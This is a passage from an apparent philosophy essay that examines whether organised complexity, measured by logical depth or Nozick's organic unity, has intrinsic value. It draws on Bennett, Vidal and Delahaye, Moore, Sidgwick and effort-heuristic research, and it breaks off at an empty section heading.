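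His final definition is slightly different. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps could itself be compressed by at least s bits. Bennett regards those s bits as ad hoc assumptions, so a larger s means stronger evidence that the string had a long history.

Someone still has to choose s, and the choice can greatly affect the depth. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) proves that, for an infinite sequence of strings, raising s by one changes the depth by amounts that grow faster than any computable function.

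According to Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process with random steps is unlikely to. To see why, suppose that a fast process with a short description did turn a shallow string into a deep one. Joining the shallow string's short, fast program to the instructions for the process would then give a short, fast program for the supposedly deep string, so that string would be shallow after all.

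Bennett illustrates the slow growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the nutrient to turn into a culture of bacteria, since free energy would fall, but the slow growth law makes this overwhelmingly unlikely to happen quickly. Adding a single bacterium greatly increases the depth and hardly changes the free energy. As the bacterium multiplies, the free energy falls a lot, but the depth barely changes because copying is easy. Similarly, a second copy of a book adds hardly any depth, whereas a second identical block of ice doubles the entropy.

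A system can also lose depth. Once it has been close to equilibrium for long enough, the evidence of its history has degraded so far that a program can reproduce its state fastest by listing the details instead of retracing that history.

Aaronson doubts that depth captures the complexity of the coffee cup. A program could draw the tendrils by storing their outlines and filling in the right mixture of milk and coffee on each side. This would take hardly longer than printing the picture, so the tendrils would have high apparent complexity but little depth.

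### Zeros, random bits and pi

Three strings, each a million bits long, bring out the differences between the measures.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Effective complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very low | Very low | Low |
| A million random bits | About a million bits | Very low | Low |
| The first million bits of pi | Very low | Very low | Higher |

A program that prints the zeros needs only a loop and the number one million, which might take a few hundred bits. A program that prints the random bits has to contain them all. The bits of pi look just as random, but a program of perhaps one or two thousand bits can calculate them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is much closer to that of the zeros. But gzip would find no repetition in the bits of pi and would leave the file at about its full length.

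None of the strings has much effective complexity. The random string's only regularity is that it looks like a million tosses of a fair coin, and the other two have short programs that describe them completely. Someone who didn't recognise pi would mistake its bits for noise and also give them a low effective complexity, but for the wrong reason. A string has high effective complexity only if it has many regularities that can't be reduced to a short rule, as a genome may well have.

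Only depth distinguishes pi from both the zeros and the random bits. Printing the zeros or copying out the random bits takes around a million steps. Computing pi with a simple formula means adding up a few hundred thousand terms, each to a million bits of precision, which takes around 10¹² steps. Other methods are much faster but need somewhat longer programs, so the depth depends on the allowance s. With an allowance of nearly a million bits, a program could just store the digits, and pi would be as shallow as the random bits.

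Even the ranking of pi above the zeros depends on the methods mathematicians know for computing pi. Nobody has ruled out a short program that prints the digits of pi almost as fast as a program can print zeros.

### Why nobody can compute these measures exactly

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose someone had such a program. She could use it in a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a Kolmogorov complexity above a million bits. If the longer program were 10,000 bits long, it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist.

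Trying every shorter program doesn't help, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which (the halting problem). Compression can show that a string is at least as simple as its compressed file, but it can't rule out a shorter description.

Proving that a string is shallow is harder than proving that it is deep. To prove that a string is deep, we can run every possible program for d steps, collect the ones that output the string, and look for a shorter version of each. Bennett notes that this takes exponential effort, but it can succeed. To prove that a string is shallow, we would have to show that some fast program has no shorter version, and there is no general way to do that.

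### Is complexity only in the description?

All these measures apply to strings, so we first have to describe the object as a string. If we record the atoms of a diamond to the nearest lattice site, the string is highly repetitive. If we record their positions precisely enough to include their thermal jitter, most of the string is noise. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1962 that the complexity of a structure depends critically on how we describe it. To measure the order in a cell, we also have to choose a computer to run the programs on and, for some measures, a coarse-graining or a line between regularity and noise.

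In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) goes further and argues that there is no objective complexity. He treats a fact as the set of possible states of the world in which it is true. An "abstraction layer" is a vocabulary of facts that an observer or machine can express, and the complexity of a statement is the smallest number of those facts needed to express it.

A row of 100 coins can be described with a vocabulary of 200 facts: "coin 1 is heads", "coin 1 is tails", and so on. Saying that the first ten coins are heads then takes ten facts. Removing the abstraction layer, for him, means admitting every set of states to the vocabulary. The states in which the first ten coins are heads form one such set, so a single fact is then enough to describe them. The same is true of any other pattern, so all patterns are equally simple.

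The proof is valid for his measure, which counts facts rather than the bits in a program. But 100 coins have 2^100 possible states, so the full vocabulary contains 2^(2^100) facts. Specifying one of them would typically take about 2^100 bits, and his measure hides that length by counting it as one fact. He also accepts that real measurements always go through some abstraction layer, and that differences in complexity can reappear when the vocabulary is finite. So the argument supports Simon's point that complexity is relative to a description, but it doesn't show that every description is equally good.

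For Kolmogorov complexity, there is a stronger reply. Any general-purpose computer A can run programs for another computer, B, if we give it an interpreter, which is a program that translates B's instructions. The shortest program on A is therefore never longer than the shortest one on B plus the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, so for every string x

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where c is the length of the longer interpreter and is the same for all strings. If c is 10,000 bits, changing computers shifts the complexity of a million random bits by at most about 1 per cent, and cannot make them simpler than a million zeros.

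For a single finite object, though, the guarantee may be useless. For any string of a million random bits, we can design a computer that prints the string whenever a program begins with 0, and runs the rest of the program as an ordinary machine would when it begins with 1. On this computer, the chosen string has a complexity of one bit, and every other string's complexity is at most one bit higher than on the ordinary machine. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for this computer has to contain the chosen string, which makes c about a million.

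A description of this computer takes a million bits on an ordinary computer but is short on this one, so its length alone doesn't show that the computer is rigged. We have to decide which machines are reasonable before we can use the theorem to learn much about any particular object. Among machines with short interpreters for one another, large differences in complexity hold on all of them, but small ones may not. A genome will be more complex than a salt crystal on every such machine, but there may be no fact about which of two symphonies is more complex.

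The theorem is less useful for depth, which Vidal and Delahaye use as the basis of their ethics, because simulating one computer on another can square the running time, a much bigger change than adding a constant. The theorem also doesn't help us choose how to turn a cell into a string of bits, and that choice can change the result more than any reasonable choice of computer.

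## Is organised complexity good in itself?

In *Universal Ethics*, the philosopher Vidal and the computer scientist Delahaye propose that organised complexity is good in itself, and they measure it by logical depth. Noise and plain repetition have little logical depth, whereas living things, symphonies and scientific theories probably have a great deal, which is why Vidal and Delahaye consider them good.

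They want an ethics that could assign a value to any physical object and that any being capable of valuing things could adopt, including robots and extraterrestrials. They argue that we can't use an ethics centred on people to judge whether it would be wrong to destroy a newly found planet full of life.

### Why depth and not energy?

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures a system's complexity by the rate at which energy flows through it, divided by its mass. This works for galaxies, animals and economies, but Vidal and Delahaye object that a painting would have no complexity by this measure, since no energy flows through it. Energy is also a poor guide to how much a machine computes, since the number of computations per unit of energy has doubled about every year and a half since the 1960s. And intricate patterns arise without energy playing any part in the Game of Life, a mathematical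 world of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.

They turn to logical depth instead, and find two values in its definition. One is the scientist's preference for short explanations, since depth concerns the shortest program. The other is that an object is worth more the longer it took to appear, assuming there was no simpler way to get it. The ethical argument depends on the second value, which the mathematics doesn't establish. We can prove mathematically that an object would take a long time to rebuild, but not that this makes it good.

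Charles Bennett had also proposed depth as "a formal measure of value" (quoted in *Algorithmic statistics*). His example was an ephemeris, a table giving the positions of the moon and planets every day for a hundred years. It contains no more information than the equations and starting positions used to calculate it, but it saves its owner the work of recalculating. That value is instrumental, since the table would be worth nothing to someone with no interest in planets. Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, later asked whether the theory of computation could supply a standard, not centred on humans, for what civilisation ought to preserve. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, claimed more modestly that depth "comes closer to measuring value" than a count of bits does, since a hot gas takes as many bits to describe as a condor's DNA.

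One of Vidal and Delahaye's examples fits the instrumental reading better than theirs. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians went to great trouble to publish tables of prime numbers. Computers can now regenerate such tables quickly, so Vidal and Delahaye say we should usually delete them. But a table's depth is a mathematical fact, so if the table was deep in 1850, it is equally deep now, and only its usefulness has fallen. A defender could say that deleting the table loses nothing because we can always rebuild it, but that would mean the point of keeping it was to have it when we needed it.

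Depth may not capture all organised complexity. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that some highly organised objects have low depth because their organisation comes from a lot of specific information rather than a long computation. A country's legal code might be an example, since no short program could work out all its provisions, but a long one could simply print them. Vidal and Delahaye call depth suitable "at least in a first approximation" and allow that a different measure might lead to a somewhat different ethics.

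### Preserve, augment, promote

Vidal and Delahaye derive three imperatives from their theory. The first is to preserve organised complexity, which includes protecting endangered species and old buildings and backing up computer files. They add that preserving a thing's function can be enough, as with vacuum-tube computers, which nobody misses because modern ones can do the same jobs.

The second imperative is to increase organised complexity. This takes time because, under the slow growth law, deep things cannot be made quickly from shallow ones.

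The third imperative is to "recursively promote" whatever preserves and augments organised complexity. A composer who writes a new piece has created organised complexity, and recording the piece makes it less likely to be lost. Someone who founds a library for recordings helps indirectly, and someone who supports a government that funds libraries helps even more indirectly. A library's burglar alarm is fairly simple, but it matters because of what it protects. This imperative therefore concerns instrumental value, and it makes the theory much harder to apply, since almost anything might eventually lead to more complexity.

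### A library with two books

Anyone who wants more organised complexity has to decide how to add it up, and Vidal and Delahaye list five rules for doing so. Suppose a library owns one book with a depth of 100 units and has money for a second. It can buy another copy or an unrelated book with a depth of 60.

| Rule | What it maximises | Two copies | Two different books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Depth of the library as a single object | Just over 100 | About 160 |
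| Additive | Sum of the books' depths | 200 | 160 |
| Egalitarian | Depth of the shallowest book | 100 | 60 |
| Elitist | Depth of the deepest book | 100 | 100 |
| Nashian | Product of the books' depths | 10,000 | 6,000 |

Under the global rule, a second copy of a book adds almost nothing, because a program can compute the text once and print it twice, whereas two unrelated books require two separate computations. The additive rule counts the second copy in full. The Nashian rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, is meant as a compromise between the egalitarian and elitist rules.

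Buying a different book is better only under the global rule. Under the elitist rule the two purchases are equally good, and under the other three the duplicate is better. Vidal and Delahaye seem to rely on the global rule when they say that destroying one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last. But they do not choose among the five rules, because they say each has arguments in its favour and the same choice arises for any theory of value, including one based on happiness.

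That reply is only partly right. A theory of happiness does have to choose between raising the total and helping the worst off, but it would normally count a second person's happiness in full even if it is identical to the first person's. Whether duplicates count is an open question for a theory based on depth, and the answer matters a great deal.

### Two identical people

The two books could instead be two people who are exact duplicates, down to their memories, and live in identical surroundings. Each has a depth of 100. One then dies painlessly in her sleep.

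Under the global rule, almost nothing has been lost, because the survivor contains nearly all the depth there was. Under the additive rule, the loss is as great as for any other person of the same depth. Under the elitist rule, there is no loss, and there would be none if anyone died except the deepest person alive.

Under the egalitarian and Nashian rules, the answer depends on whether the dead woman still counts as a component. If she does, her depth falls close to zero once her body has decayed, and so do the minimum and the product. If she doesn't, the minimum stays at 100 and the product falls from 10,000 to 100. But whether the product falls in this second case depends on the units. In units two hundred times larger, each woman has a depth of one half, and the death raises the product from a quarter to a half.

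The global rule has milder consequences for ordinary people. Any two people share most of their genes, and two people from the same town also share much of their language and culture. Under the rule, the more someone resembles others, the less value her existence adds, so the last speaker of a language would count for more than one of a million speakers of another. Vidal and Delahaye welcome this result for animals, saying that their ethics naturally leads to more care for members of rare species. But they reject it for people, whom they would give equal rights. It is hard to see how a single rule could justify both positions without appealing to some other value.

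### Where do the verdicts come from?

Vidal and Delahaye discuss several hard cases openly. In each, we can ask whether depth produces the verdict or whether another value does.

They admit that applying their theory strictly would "at first sight" make a genius more valuable than an average person. They reject this because unequal worth would cause serious social and political difficulties, and because equal rights seem most compatible with democracy and therefore with "global social efficiency". If equality matters for its own sake, it is a second intrinsic value. If it matters only because equal societies produce more complexity, the theory needs no second value, but people would have equal rights only as long as equality produced more complexity. They might do better to argue that nobody knows whether geniuses are deeper, since a mind that can prove new theorems need not take longer to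 compute than one that can raise children and run a farm.

They conclude that society should not free a murderer, because he has destroyed organised complexity and may destroy more, but should not execute him either, because he has plenty of his own. This follows from the three imperatives, but so would less familiar verdicts. If the murderer were a great composer who would write ten more symphonies in freedom, those symphonies would count in favour of releasing him, whereas most people think they should count for nothing.

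The theory also has trouble explaining what was wrong with the murder. A body still has nearly all of its structure just after death, and a killer who could freeze his victim without damaging the cells would destroy very little depth. Vidal and Delahaye could answer that a frozen body creates nothing new, but then the victim's value would lie in producing complexity.

Vidal and Delahaye do judge political systems by depth. They say that to compare a dictatorship and a democracy of equal complexity, we should look at how much complexity each would go on to preserve and create, and that if totalitarian societies turned out to do better, "then they should be preferred". They believe that democracies do better, because they are more favourable to diversity, art, science and the flourishing of people. But on their theory, fear and torture would count against a dictatorship only through their effect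 on complexity. A reader who would still oppose the dictatorship if it preserved and created more complexity is relying on some other value.

Vidal and Delahaye include the Bitcoin ledger, a public record of payments in a digital currency, among their favourable examples. To add a block of payments, computers try one number after another until a fixed scrambling formula, applied to the block and the number, gives a result below a set threshold. This takes an enormous number of guesses. Vidal and Delahaye say that this gives the ledger great depth, which makes it almost impossible to forge, and that the ledger links depth with intrinsic value in practice.

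They are probably right that the ledger is deep. Leaving out part of each winning number and searching for it again would make a program that prints the ledger shorter but extremely slow. However, the only purpose of the original search for these numbers is to make forgery difficult. A ledger with no payments in it could take just as many guesses and be about as deep, and it is hard to say what would be good about it.

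Minimalist art raises the opposite problem, because a canvas painted in a single shade of white has hardly any depth. Vidal and Delahaye suggest that the computational content of such art may lie in new relations between the work and the world. But if those relations count, a flag or a wedding ring can be assigned any depth, and the theory no longer measures the object itself.

Mondol (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value*, also uses depth as a measure of artistic value. Mondol describes an art lover who prized a painting of random dots after the painter explained that the dots represented his relationships, and grants that depth ignores this sort of cultural context. Yet Mondol also infers that Jackson Pollock's drip paintings must have short, slow programs, and so be deep, because people recognise them as masterpieces. If people's opinions can establish that a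 painting is deep, its depth can't be an independent reason to agree with them.

Few people have replied to Vidal and Delahaye in print. The fullest reply is *Complex-Information Ethics Theory* by Solis (2022), a physician who has a similar theory of his own. He argues that symphonies, novels and microprocessors are not complex systems, because they don't organise themselves and have no interacting parts that adapt without central control. He says an alien who came across a Raphael would see a canvas with pigments on it. For Solis, such things have instrumental value for the people who understand them.

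He also argues that an artefact can count as deep only if we include the depth of its maker, in which case a microprocessor would be deeper than the people who designed it. This doesn't follow, because the shortest program for a microprocessor's design need not simulate its designers. But Vidal and Delahaye invite the objection when they ask whether the history of a human being should start at birth, at the origin of life or at the origin of the universe. The running time of a shortest program doesn't depend on a starting date, so the question makes sense only if they mean the effort that actually went into making something, which is a different quantity. For example, a painter who spent ten years tossing a coin to place every dot would put in a lot of effort, but the painting would still be shallow.

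### Equal depth, joy and misery

Vidal and Delahaye assume that the interactions that build up a structure amount to a computation, so we can think of a whole life as a computation. Imagine two worlds, each containing one person who leaves no works behind. One person lives in almost constant joy and the other in almost constant misery. If the happy life is deeper, we can add to the miserable person's world a sealed disk that nobody will ever read, holding the output of a computation long enough to make the two worlds equally deep.

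The theory then implies that the two worlds are equally good, and hardly anyone would agree. Vidal and Delahaye do try to account for happiness. They say pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive and reproducing, and so to preserve organised complexity. Stress makes animals less fit to reproduce, while happy people tend to build up their skills and relationships. They also count hurting someone as bad because it makes the person less effective and damages "structural richness". All of this may be true in ordinary life, but the sealed disk has already made up for any complexity lost to misery, and the theory gives no weight to the misery itself.

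Pi poses a similar problem for the view that depth is the only intrinsic good, because a long enough printout of its digits would then be worth as much as a person. In the abstract of his 1988 paper on depth, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Bennett gives the human body and the digits of pi as examples of objects that "contain internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history".

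Solis avoids some of these results by counting only "net positive" complexity as good. He excludes complex things that needlessly harm others, and simple organisms, such as the plague bacterium, that cause misery to more complex ones. But then misery counts against a thing directly, however intricate the thing is. He argues that complex systems have intrinsic value because without them there would be no moral agents, and so no ethics. He is treating something we can't do without as good in itself, which is the first of the two mistakes that Moore's isolation test was meant to prevent.

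### Depth as one good among several

A pluralist can accept that the joyful world is better and still hold that depth adds some value of its own, because a matched comparison can't rule that out. But depth is easy to produce, which makes this view harder to defend.

Suppose a composer spends a year on a symphony, and we count every operation her brain performs that year towards the symphony's depth. A common but very rough estimate is that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which comes to about 3 × 10^22 over the year. The fastest supercomputers perform around 10^18 operations a second. One of them could do as much work in under nine hours by repeatedly scrambling a number, using a formula with no known shortcut, and occasionally saving a result. If depth has enough weight to make the symphony noticeably better, it makes the file of scrambled numbers better by about as much. The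 pluralist could also count the evolution of the human brain towards the symphony's depth, but the machine could match that by running for longer.

It seems more promising to say that complexity has little value alone but improves other goods, as in Moore's organic unities. Dmytry, a LessWrong user, suggests something close to this in the post *Complexity based moral values*. Happiness that comes from rich experiences, processed by intricate brain circuits, seems worth pursuing, whereas happiness from a wire, a resistor and a battery seems revolting, which Dmytry attributes to the simplicity of the arrangement. He also thinks that our concern for people behaves like the complexity of a combined string, which is close to the sum of its parts' complexities when the parts have little in common, but not when they are near-duplicates. On this view, one person's torture could matter more than any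 number of nearly identical specks of dust in people's eyes.

Some commenters on the post object that taking complexity at face value as a goal would mean maximising entropy, and so favouring a hot soup of particles. This is a good objection if complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, but it doesn't apply to depth, because a hot soup has little depth.

Another commenter says that people want others to be happy for specific reasons that merely happen to be complicated. We are glad when someone enjoys a painting, but not when she is happy because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars she saw on her way to work is prime. Dmytry answers that this rule is far simpler than the image recognition involved in enjoying art. The commenter's defenders reply that the car rule is only an example of an arbitrary rule, and that a random rule as complex as human taste would look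 just as pointless. One of them asks whether Dmytry would take a pill that made his happiness depend on a much more complicated formula unrelated to anything he now cares about.

The pill is a good test because it increases complexity and leaves out everything else that makes art worth enjoying. We can test Dmytry's wire the same way. Suppose a computer spends a year calculating each pulse of current, and the resulting pleasure feels exactly the same as before. The arrangement is now very complicated but hardly more attractive. The revulsion probably has more to do with the absence of friends, achievements and contact with the world than with the wire's simplicity.

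Another reply distinguishes "our values are complex" from "we value complexity". Dmytry's examples support the first claim fairly well. A full description of what people care about would be long, and many of those things are intricate. But as another commenter puts it, the complexity is "a result, not a cause" of what people value.

### Do people simply value effort?

If depth isn't what makes symphonies good, it may still appeal to people because they take effort as a sign of quality. When they hear that a deep object takes a long time to make, they would think of the work that must have gone into it and conclude that it is good.

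The psychologists Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt tested this tendency, which they called the effort heuristic, in three experiments published in 2004. According to the encyclopedia article *Effort heuristic*, everyone in the first experiment read the same poem, but some were told that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more, thought it better and judged it to be worth more money.

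In the second experiment, self-identified experts and non-experts rated two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half heard that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People tended to favour whichever painting they believed had taken longer. Because each painting was presented with both times, a difference in quality between the two would not explain this pattern.

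The poem's depth was the same for every reader, so depth can't explain why their ratings differed. But the result doesn't show that depth is irrelevant. Readers may have treated the hours as a clue to qualities they had trouble judging, and a defender of depth could say that depth was one of them.

The evidence for the heuristic is also weaker than it first looked. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the first two experiments with participants recruited online. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that the result for the paintings replicated but the one for the poem did not, and that a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results.

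Other work suggests that what people infer from effort depends on what they already believe. *Of great art and untalented artists* (2008) reports two experiments in which the inference changed when participants were first introduced to the idea that good art takes talent rather than effort. *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, even reports an "effort-derogation effect" in a study of drawings by ordinary people.

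The effort heuristic probably explains some of the appeal of depth in paintings, but it can't explain all of it. People who believe that nobody designed condors or rainforests still think that destroying them would be a terrible loss. They may think so because condors can suffer, because rainforests are beautiful or because neither could be replaced. All of these reasons would remain even if biologists discovered a short, fast program for producing a condor's genome, which would show that the genome had always been shallow.

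## Is order good if nobody ever experiences it?

Most of the order in a rainforest is out of sight, in roots, fungi and cells that no biologist will ever examine. If intricate order is good in itself, this hidden order counts too, and it would still count if nobody could ever see the forest. Moore and Henry Sidgwick, another Cambridge philosopher, disagreed about a similar question, whether it makes sense to value beauty that nobody can ever experience.

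### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick wrote that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He thought that people who see the alternatives clearly will agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only as far as they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human lives, though he knew that artists sometimes work without thinking about who will see the result. He added that when people call beauty objective, they usually mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty could exist without any mind.

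Moore quotes this passage in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replies that he does think it rational. He asks us to imagine a world as beautiful as we can make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and another that is a heap of filth, containing everything that disgusts us most. No human being has ever lived in or seen either world, and none ever can. Moore thinks it is better that the beautiful world should exist, and that anyone who could produce one of the two ought to produce that one.

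Sidgwick's claim was universal, so one exception would refute it, and Moore deliberately chose an extreme one. He concedes that nobody is likely to face such a choice. Our actual choices may affect conscious beings, and he thinks some of those possible effects always matter more than mere beauty. In the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he even says that a beautiful object has "comparatively little value" if nobody is conscious of it, but any value at all is enough for his argument.

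A reader can prefer the beautiful world without accepting Moore's inference that, if it is better than the ugly one, its existence must add something good. If the ugly world is worth −5 and the beautiful world 0, the beautiful world is better but adds nothing good. Sidgwick's principle would still fail in that case, because the filth would be bad regardless of its effect on human lives. But to show that the beautiful world is good, Moore would have to compare it with an empty universe.

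Moore's comparison also has little to do with order. If the filth were like filth on Earth, it would be full of bacteria, mould and half-rotted plants, and it could easily be more intricate than the mountains and the stars. The main difference between the two worlds is how they would seem to us if we were there.

Moore seems to have changed his mind. At the end of *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), he remarks that nothing seems intrinsically good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing seems intrinsically bad unless it contains some feeling. If he is right, both unseen worlds are neutral. But he doesn't argue for these remarks or mention his earlier example, so they show that his intuition was unstable, not that it was wrong.

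He also says there that every intrinsic good seems to be a complex whole with a considerable variety of factors, so even intense pleasure would be no good entirely by itself. But he insists that bad and indifferent things can be complex too, so on this view a thing must be complex to be intrinsically good, but its complexity doesn't make it good.

Other philosophers have sided with Sidgwick on beauty. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes beauty, harmony and proportion "in objects contemplated". But the meaning of "good" doesn't settle the dispute. Hurka points out in *Value Theory* that we can call a state that involves no minds good without contradicting ourselves, so the view that all value requires a mind is a substantive claim that others can deny.

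### Moore's organic unities

Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. This principle of organic unities may seem to help those who defend the value of order. His own example is the awareness of a beautiful object. With made-up numbers, the object might be worth 1 when nobody sees it and bare awareness might be worth 0, yet awareness of the object might be worth 50.

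Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, distinguishes two ways to account for the extra 49. On the holistic reading, which was Moore's own, the object is still worth 1 when someone sees it, and the extra 49 belong to the whole rather than to either part. On the conditionality reading, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts change in value when they come together, so the object might be worth 50 while someone is looking at it and 1 the rest of the time.

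Moore couldn't accept the conditionality reading because he thought a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties. In a 1922 passage quoted in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, he wrote that the same thing cannot have intrinsic value in some circumstances and lack it in others, or have more of it in some than in others.

Hurka shows that the two readings can always give the same total, although one may express a particular view better. One example is the view that it is good for a vicious person to suffer deserved punishment. If the pain itself became good, we should simply be pleased about it. In *Value Theory*, Hurka argues that we should respond more sombrely, because the pain is good as deserved but still bad as pain, and the holistic reading captures this.

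The choice of reading makes no difference to the value of an object that nobody sees. That value is whatever number we started with, and the principle doesn't set that number. We could have chosen 0 or 20 instead of 1.

Despite its name, the principle also doesn't imply that unity is good. Followers of Hegel had used "organic" for wholes whose parts depend on one another, as the organs of a body do. Moore borrowed the word for his principle about adding up values, but stipulated that it implied no causal relation between the parts. The parts of a picture, for example, don't keep one another in existence, but each may be essential to the picture's value.

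The parts of a whole in Moore's sense can be only loosely connected. Hurka's example is equality, since someone might think it good that two people are equally happy, in addition to the good of each person's happiness. The two need never have met. A watch is much more tightly unified, but it may have no more intrinsic value than its unassembled parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Moore's argument against defining "good" also applies to unity, because we can still ask whether a unified thing is good.

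Some philosophers want to keep the view that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes how they could deal with malicious pleasure, which seems thoroughly bad even though pleasure is good. They can say that "being pleased" is too incomplete to have any value until we specify what the person is pleased about. If the same reply works for Moore's example, the awareness of a particular beautiful object is good in itself, and we need not assign any value to the object alone.

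### Nozick's unity in diversity

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, meaning how far it unifies diverse material. A thing has more value if its material is more diverse or its unity is tighter. A flawless crystal is tightly unified but not very diverse, and a rubbish dump is diverse but not very unified, so neither would have much value. Hurka says that Hegel and the British philosopher F. H. Bradley held a similar view before Nozick.

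Nozick's theory implies Moore's principle, because if two unified things join to form a larger unity, the result has more unity, and so more value, than the two had separately. But someone can accept Moore's principle and reject Nozick's theory.

*The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021), a blog post, explains that Nozick's main argument starts from how people already rank things. In art, people tend to think more highly of works that unify varied forms, colours and themes than of monotonous ones. In science, they prefer theories that explain diverse data, so they rank Newton's theory of gravity, which covers falling apples as well as planets, above Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Among organisms, they rank humans above worms, and a human body unifies a greater variety of specialised parts. Nozick inferred that organic unity best explains all these rankings.

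He allowed that other things, such as pleasure, might be good too, but he worked on the assumption that organic unity accounts for "almost all differences in intrinsic value" (quoted in Wang 2007, *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity*). He put the theory forward very tentatively, saying he didn't think it important to believe his own explanations.

Nozick's evidence is fairly thin. *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* points out that he didn't survey these fields systematically or discuss contrary views, and gives a preference for films with simple storylines as a counterexample. A conspiracy theory can also connect hundreds of unrelated events to a single plot without being valuable. The rankings may have other explanations too. Scientists, for example, may prize unity in a theory mainly because they take it as a sign that the theory is true.

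Nozick's examples are even less helpful for judging unseen order, because in each comparison the more unified thing also comes with a difference in what somebody experiences. People look at paintings and think about theories, and humans have much richer minds than worms. The comparisons therefore can't show whether unity is good when nobody experiences it.

Nozick's view of where values come from also complicates the case of a world without minds. According to Wang, Nozick gave considerable weight to the idea that people choose that values exist but do not choose what those values are like. Mathematicians sometimes say, similarly, that people created numbers and then discovered facts about them. On this view, an undiscovered cave in our universe could be valuable because people here have chosen that values exist. It is less clear whether anything would have value in a universe that never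 contained anyone to make that choice.

### Ranking, tyranny and pain

To rank things by organic unity, we have to know how diversity and unity combine. Hailwood, a critic whom Wang discusses, objects that Nozick doesn't explain this in enough detail. Suppose a rainforest scores 9 for diversity and 3 for unity, while a tiger scores 5 and 6. If we multiply the scores, the tiger ranks higher, with 30 to the rainforest's 27. If we add them, the rainforest ranks higher, with 12 to the tiger's 11. Nozick doesn't say whether to multiply or add, or how to arrive at the scores.

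Wang replies that vagueness is a serious fault only if it keeps us from using the theory, and tries to fit organic unity into two existing forms of utilitarianism. The first, adapted from the philosopher R. M. Hare, aims to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. Parents might still encourage their children to visit art museums rather than play video games, but only because this satisfies more preferences overall. Wang accepts that the pursuit of organic unity is then "purely instrumental", which gives up the claim that unity is good in itself. The second, based on David Brink's work, can keep ideals that people don't prefer, but would still need a way to measure unity.

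Measuring unity might also be unwelcome, because it could imply that some human lives are worth more than others. *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* calls that idea abhorrent, but expresses doubt that everyone is equally good at unifying diverse elements. Vidal and Delahaye faced the same problem when logical depth seemed to make geniuses more valuable than other people.

An efficient tyranny could also have a high degree of organic unity. The ruler might take engineers, judges, informers and poets from a dozen peoples and make them all serve a single plan. Hurka similarly asks whether an individual self couldn't be as unified around evil ends as around good ones.

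Nozick's defender can answer that a tyrant reduces overall unity by breaking up families, friendships and his subjects' own plans. That may often be true, but then the case against tyranny depends on adding up all the unity gained and lost, which nobody knows how to do. If the tyrant took over a scattered population whose members had little to do with one another, he might even increase overall unity.

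Nozick also tried to explain disvalue in terms of organic unity. He called words such as "celebrate" and "care for" verbs of unity, because someone who celebrates a valuable thing forms a new organic unity with it. Someone who scorns or destroys it breaks that connection. He thought whole societies are drawn to evil, as in Nazi Germany, because of distorting circumstances and because people who cannot achieve value themselves try to stop others from achieving it.

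This may explain what is wrong with hating good things, but it doesn't explain why pain is bad. Pain often signals disruption in the body and can cause more of it, but Hurka asks whether pain is contrary to unity in itself. It doesn't seem to be, since someone in chronic pain can have a very well-integrated life. A lack of unity also doesn't seem like the kind of thing that could make pain bad, since a heap of sand has hardly any unity and is only worthless, not bad.

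### Why care about unity?

Nozick developed his theory partly to explain why anyone should be moral. Other philosophers had argued that immoral people contradict themselves. Nozick imagined an immoral man replying that, if he had to choose, he would give up being consistent. Nozick's own answer was that immoral behaviour makes people's lives less valuable, whether or not they feel the loss. But the same man could reply that he would rather give up organic unity than be moral.

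A defender can reply that his indifference proves nothing. Moore argued in *Ethics* that a thing's intrinsic goodness is not the same as anyone's attitude towards it, so unity could be good even if nobody cared about it. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens Nozick's main argument, which relied on people's attitudes. If people's rankings are good evidence that unity is valuable, their indifference to unity in other cases should count as evidence against it.

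*The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* adds that pleasure seems obviously good, but it is hard to see why value would consist in organic unity. Nozick held that valuable things are alluring, but he apparently never explained why organic unity should be alluring.

### The last man and the crystal cave

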